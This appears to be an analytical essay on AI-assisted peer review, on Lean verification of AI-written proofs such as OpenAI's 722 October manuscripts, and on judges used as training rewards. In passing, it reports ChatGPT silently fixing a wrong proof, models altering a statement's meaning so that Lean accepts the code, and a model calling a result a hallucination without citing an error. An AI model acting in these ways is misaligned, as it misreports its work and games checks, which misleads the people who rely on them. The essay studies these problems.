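A better prompt can reduce leniency. When Akella and colleagues added instructions on how to use the scale and let the models reason for longer, the average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points. They made both changes at once, so the benefit of each is unclear. Lower scores for weak papers also don't guarantee fairer scores for disruptive ones, because a model can lower every paper's score and keep the same ranking.

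Several proposals would limit what an AI reviewer decides. Domingo (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Lifecycle of Scientific Manuscripts*, would restrict AI to technical checks and leave potentially paradigm-shifting work to people. Someone would first have to recognise that work, and the journals Siler and colleagues studied were poor at doing so. Technical checks are not necessarily neutral either, since Mahoney's referees criticised a paper's methods when they disliked its result.

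The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a safer rule for grant proposals. As *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes it, a language model picks out the lowest-scoring proposals and two experts briefly review them. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both experts judge it weak. If the three err independently, each with a probability of 0.3, a good proposal has a 2.7% chance of early rejection. That chance rises if the experts know that the model marked the proposal as weak and let this influence them. The rule also doesn't protect good proposals from rejection in the full review.

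A right of reply lets authors explain why a paper's conflict with earlier work is not an error. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, propose AI as a first-line reviewer whose reports authors can see and contest. King and Worthington suggest that authors submit the paper with an AI review produced using the journal's official prompt and their response to that review. The editor could then run another AI review with a private prompt and call in a human referee if necessary. The private prompt is important because authors can test their papers against the official one before submitting. But if both reviews use the same model, they may contain the same mistake.

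Registered reports, which Nesseler recommends, come closest to removing the bias that Mahoney found. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing whatever they find. Referees therefore can't mark down a trial's methods because of its result. The approach suits planned experiments such as LEAP but can't help with accidental discoveries, and a referee who is certain of the accepted view may still think the question isn't worth asking.

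Others expect AI to make evaluation more open. Elephant in the Lab's *AI as a tool to counteract anti innovative scientific systems* argues that well-designed AI evaluation could identify risky but promising research and counteract entrenched biases within disciplines. This is possible in principle because a journal can instruct and retest a model far more easily than it can retrain thousands of referees. The journal would first need a way to measure whether its instructions work.

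Current trials of AI reviewing mostly don't measure how it treats papers that break with earlier work. At NeurIPS 2026, the organisers randomly assign reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a language model or with structured help. Senior reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing which group produced them. EMNLP 2026 shows authors the AI reviews only after they have answered the human ones, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews are. Baumann and colleagues, who describe both trials, also want conferences to test AI reviewers against manipulation, limit false alarms and publish their prompts. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) adds that any check built into reviewing becomes a policy lever, so its designers should state their assumptions and let researchers debate the risks.

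None of these studies repeated Mahoney's experiment with an AI reviewer. A journal could do so for little money by having a model score the methods in a few hundred manuscripts and in copies of them with the results reversed.

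## Checking new results produced by AI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. An automated fact-checker has little evidence for judging results like these. Its model did not learn them in training, a search may find only the manuscript itself, and older papers may be based on the opposite assumption. If someone has also written the proof in Lean, a computer can check it without any of these sources.

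### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem as a formal statement and its proof as computer code. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the kernel as a small trusted program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel accepts only steps that follow from the axioms or from theorems already proved, so it checks a proof that overturns a famous conjecture the same way as one that confirms it.

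*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A correct proof rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square cannot be negative, and neither can *x* + 1 in this range. A wrong proof rewrites it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Lean would not accept that step, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1.

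Lean is software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, mentions a past soundness bug, which could have let the kernel accept an invalid proof. The main safeguard, described in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This safeguard matters most for proofs too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

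A file of Lean code can also look like a proof without being one, because the keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing step and an extra axiom can assume the result. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks readers to confirm that the whole project compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the theorem and ran his own checks on it. Xena notes that by mid-November nobody had run such tests systematically on OpenAI's October release.

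### What Lean leaves to people

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the claim in the paper. According to the Lean reference manual, a check is meaningful only if they match. Suppose a paper claims that a single number exceeds every term of a certain infinite sequence. If the translator reverses the order of "there is a number" and "for every term", the Lean statement may mean only that each term is exceeded by some number. That is true of any sequence, so Lean will accept a proof of it, but the paper's claim remains unproved.

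Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, measured how well automated methods catch such changes, using 2,183 pairs, each made up of a claim in words and a Lean statement. A language-model judge caught 63.3% of the altered statements. Their own method generates statements that should follow from the original claim and others that should not, then tests which follow from the Lean version. It caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones.

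The accepted view can influence the verdict again when a judge compares a claim with its Lean statement. A judge that has learned that a conjecture is true might mistake a faithful statement of its disproof for a translation error. In *Magenta* (2026), the prompt for this judge forbids it to solve the problem or prefer its own conclusion. Such an instruction may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to rely only on the answer key reduced the influence of its memory but did not remove it.

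Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof can differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asked for a Lean version. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who treated that proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted an incorrect argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced in September that its model had proved that a solution can blow up, or become infinite, in a finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean theorem assumes more, so it doesn't establish the paper's estimate. Bastounis and colleagues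 do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues show that translating arbitrary mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve in every case. But this is a worst-case result, and an expert can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, especially if the statement and its definitions are short.

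A formal statement may faithfully express a theorem that doesn't answer the question people care about. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The physicists who were examining the proof later released its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the million-dollar prize problem explicitly excludes. A fact-checker could correctly report that the theorem is proved, but not that the prize problem is solved.

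### The October manuscripts

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts cover 372 problems or groups of related results. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a formal proof at 42%.

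The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions.

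None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code protects against errors, because the three shared a single mistake and about 55% of all the manuscripts had no code. A mistake occurring at random would have had a better than even chance of being in a manuscript without code. The way Lean's kernel works is a stronger reason to trust the formal proofs.

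Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal OpenAI audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the audit found it, whether a person or a model noticed the error also matters, because a model that catches such errors could help with the many manuscripts that have no formal proof.

Experts can check only some of these manuscripts by hand. Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the release to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI also released the wrong proofs it discarded, a fact-checker could estimate how often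 the model produces a convincing but wrong proof, and use that rate as a prior for the unchecked manuscripts.

### Results that experts did not expect

Some of the new results contradict what most experts believed. On 26 October OpenAI released its model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem. The Hindustan Times reports that the hypothesis had long been assumed true and that its failure has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions answered in the October manuscripts ran contrary to expert opinion. They suspected the model had posed these questions itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them.

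A case in statistics is easier to check. When researchers test many hypotheses at once, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among reported findings, at or below a chosen target. Its inventors proved that it works for independent data. For years, experts assumed that it also works for correlated data with a normal distribution when the tests look for deviations in both directions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* describes how Edgar Dobriban of the University of Pennsylvania used the model to construct a counterexample, in which the target rate is 0.1 but the actual rate is 0.104.

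Dobriban confirmed the excess with simulations and published the code, so a sceptic can check the result without following the proof. The share of false alarms in a simulated dataset is between 0 and 1, so if it averages about 0.1, its standard deviation is at most about 0.3. With 90,000 simulated datasets, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.001, which makes the excess of 0.004 at least about four standard errors. A fact-checker that can run code could test this claim itself, whatever its model had learned about the procedure.

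*A Discovery by Accident?*, a newsletter essay by vzocca, discusses an AI disproof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nine mathematicians checked the proof. In the essay, vzocca attributes the result to "truth-blind generation" rather than mathematical understanding. Even if that is right, it does not weaken the proof, because the mathematicians' verdict did not depend on how the model found the argument.

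An internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, it can also be matched smoothly, without creases. The main paper constructs infinitely many spaces that match the sphere continuously, then uses a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s to show that they cannot match it smoothly, as 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports. Most experts don't necessarily believe an open conjecture, so this disproof doesn't by itself show that they were wrong.

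IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* counts six papers totaling about 465 pages. The Lean proof takes a different route from the main paper and covers only the central claim, that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. It doesn't cover the further claims, such as the existence of infinitely many different smooth versions, so a fact-checker has to assess each claim separately.

When Lean covers a claim, a passed check should persuade even someone who strongly doubted it. Suppose experts give a conjecture a 5% chance of being false, and a Lean check always passes a correct disproof but passes a wrong one once in 1,000 times because of a bug or a mistranslated statement. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and a passed check raises the probability that the conjecture is false from 5% to 98%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about the translation into Lean, so a sceptic should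 start by reading the formal statement.

### How language models judged the new proofs

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Lee recounts that the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite as a proof without a complete expert audit. Lee does not name the result, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the model was wrong to reject it. The advice to wait for an audit was reasonable for a manuscript without a formal proof. But calling a result a hallucination means judging it wrong, and if the model had found no specific error, it should have answered "not enough information".

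The evidence that models pass faulty work is clearer. The judge tested by Mohammad and Sheikh missed more than a third of altered statements, and ChatGPT fixed the wrong proof about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 without saying so. A model can do better with a more precise question. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra Ultra that they were worried about the translation of one lemma in the Navier-Stokes paper. In under four minutes it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives and gave the relevant lines of code. The example doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch without that hint.

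Human experts have been willing to rely on the formal check. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games and left the stronger version open. OpenAI's model later proved the stronger version. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly came with a Lean formalisation, but that he expected to need time to digest it.

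### Asking authors to show understanding

A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to find the November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

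Many of the October manuscripts will be harder to understand. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem and concluded that, as a journal editor, they would have thrown it away. Either reader could have rejected a correct result because of how the model wrote it, rather than out of attachment to the accepted view.

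STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI-written papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions received.

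The video tests whether a person can explain the argument, not whether the theorem is true, since someone could explain a wrong proof fluently or struggle to present a correct one. Still, an author who understands the work is more likely to notice that a formal statement omits a condition or that the written proof differs from the Lean version. A good explanation could also keep readers like Bauerschmidt from dismissing a correct but badly written paper. Authors have further reason to check their work when they submit it publicly under their own names, because other researchers can see their mistakes.

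### An enzyme system without a proof checker

There is no equivalent of Lean for claims about enzymes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the system's function was still unknown in early October.

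The announcement combines several claims, and each needs different evidence. Another group can search the same databases to confirm that the DNA sequences exist. To learn what the enzymes do, researchers have to produce them in a laboratory, test what they act on, and see whether the effect disappears when they disable the part they think is responsible. A second laboratory then has to get the same result. A language model can judge whether these experiments are well designed, but researchers still have to run them to get the results.

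An earlier AI announcement shows why such tests matter. In 2023, a study reported that a system called GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Mossel (2026) recounts in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that experts later found many of them were chemically unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. A fact-checker that accepted the original number would have wrongly counted many of these structures as discoveries.

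Some machines can do the experiments themselves. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Like the kernel in mathematics, an experiment provides a check that doesn't depend on what most papers assert. But measurements contain noise, and a faulty instrument can mislead a robot as easily as a person, so replication is still necessary.

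The dispute over the enzyme system is about whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

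A literature search cannot settle this, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. Mossel describes a similar mistake in everyday use, when a model reports that it could not find a result by searching and the user concludes that the result is new. Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to AI publish the training code, searchable training data, the model, and the full record of prompts and responses. In the enzyme case, a record of the agents' instructions and searches would show how much people had guided them, and searchable training data would show whether the model had been trained on the unpublished work.

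If the Copenhagen team and the Claude agents found the same enzyme system independently, each finding partially replicates the other. The overlap could then strengthen the case that the system is real, even though it weakens Anthropic's claim to novelty. If one search drew on the other, the second adds little support.

Lean doesn't settle questions of credit either. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), a critic of OpenAI's earlier results argued that the company should meet the same academic standards as human researchers. A proof can be correct even if its authors fail to credit earlier work, so fact-checkers should judge its truth and novelty separately.

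### When a judge supplies the reward

A biased judge does more damage when it is used to train a model than when it checks a single result. To make a model more factual, a developer can have it answer many questions, have a judge grade the answers, and adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. If the judge favours the accepted view, this training makes the model less likely to give correct answers that contradict that view.

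Suppose the reward is +1 for an answer that the judge passes, −1 for one that it fails, and 0 for an abstention. The expected reward for answering is then

expected reward = 2 × P(judge passes the answer) − 1

The model should answer only if the judge is more likely than not to pass the answer. The table compares three imaginary judges. The accurate judge passes all correct answers and no wrong ones. Among answers that contradict the consensus, the conservative judge passes only 20% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, while the lenient judge passes all of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones.

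| Answer that contradicts the consensus | Accurate judge | Conservative judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed by a strong trial, 84% likely to be correct | +0.68 | −0.66 | +0.97 |
| Without new evidence, 5% likely to be correct | −0.90 | −0.98 | +0.81 |

Training with the accurate judge teaches the model to give the answer backed by the trial and to abstain when there is no new evidence. With the conservative judge, the model scores better by abstaining in both cases, even though the answer backed by the trial would usually be right. The result may be worse than abstaining if the conservative judge always passes the accepted view, because stating that view then earns +1 and the model learns to repeat it even against strong evidence.

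People usually object that a more lenient judge would reward fabrication, and the last column supports this. Under the lenient judge, an unsupported challenge to the consensus scores 0.81 on average, so a model would learn to produce such challenges whenever they sound plausible. Most of them are wrong, so this could do more harm than occasionally suppressing a correct finding. Making the judge less strict on all claims therefore only replaces one fault with the other. The judge has to distinguish between the cases in the table's two rows, which requires reading the evidence.

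A judge can reject some correct findings without discouraging the model from reporting them. When a finding is 84% likely to be correct, training favors answering over abstaining as long as the judge passes at least 60% of correct answers of this kind and fails the wrong ones. If the judge rejected more than about 40% of the correct answers, the model would learn to abstain. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests with false answer keys, GPT-4o's false rejection rate was far above 40% and GPT-5's was far below it. Rates for real findings could differ, but if they were similar, training with GPT-4o as the judge would suppress such answers, while training with GPT-5 would not.

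The choice of what to reward matters as much as the judge's leniency. When Mohammad and Sheikh used their score for faithful translation to choose among a model's attempts, the share of altered Lean statements fell by 47%. Bastounis and colleagues warn that the share could rise if the only goal is code that Lean accepts, because a model can meet that goal by changing the meaning of the text. A developer could reduce the influence of the accepted view by rewarding answers that a formal proof or a replicated experiment has confirmed. This works well in mathematics, where the check can run during training. In medicine, the confirming trial may take years, and until then the reward has to come from a judge that can recognise good evidence for a result that contradicts the accepted view.
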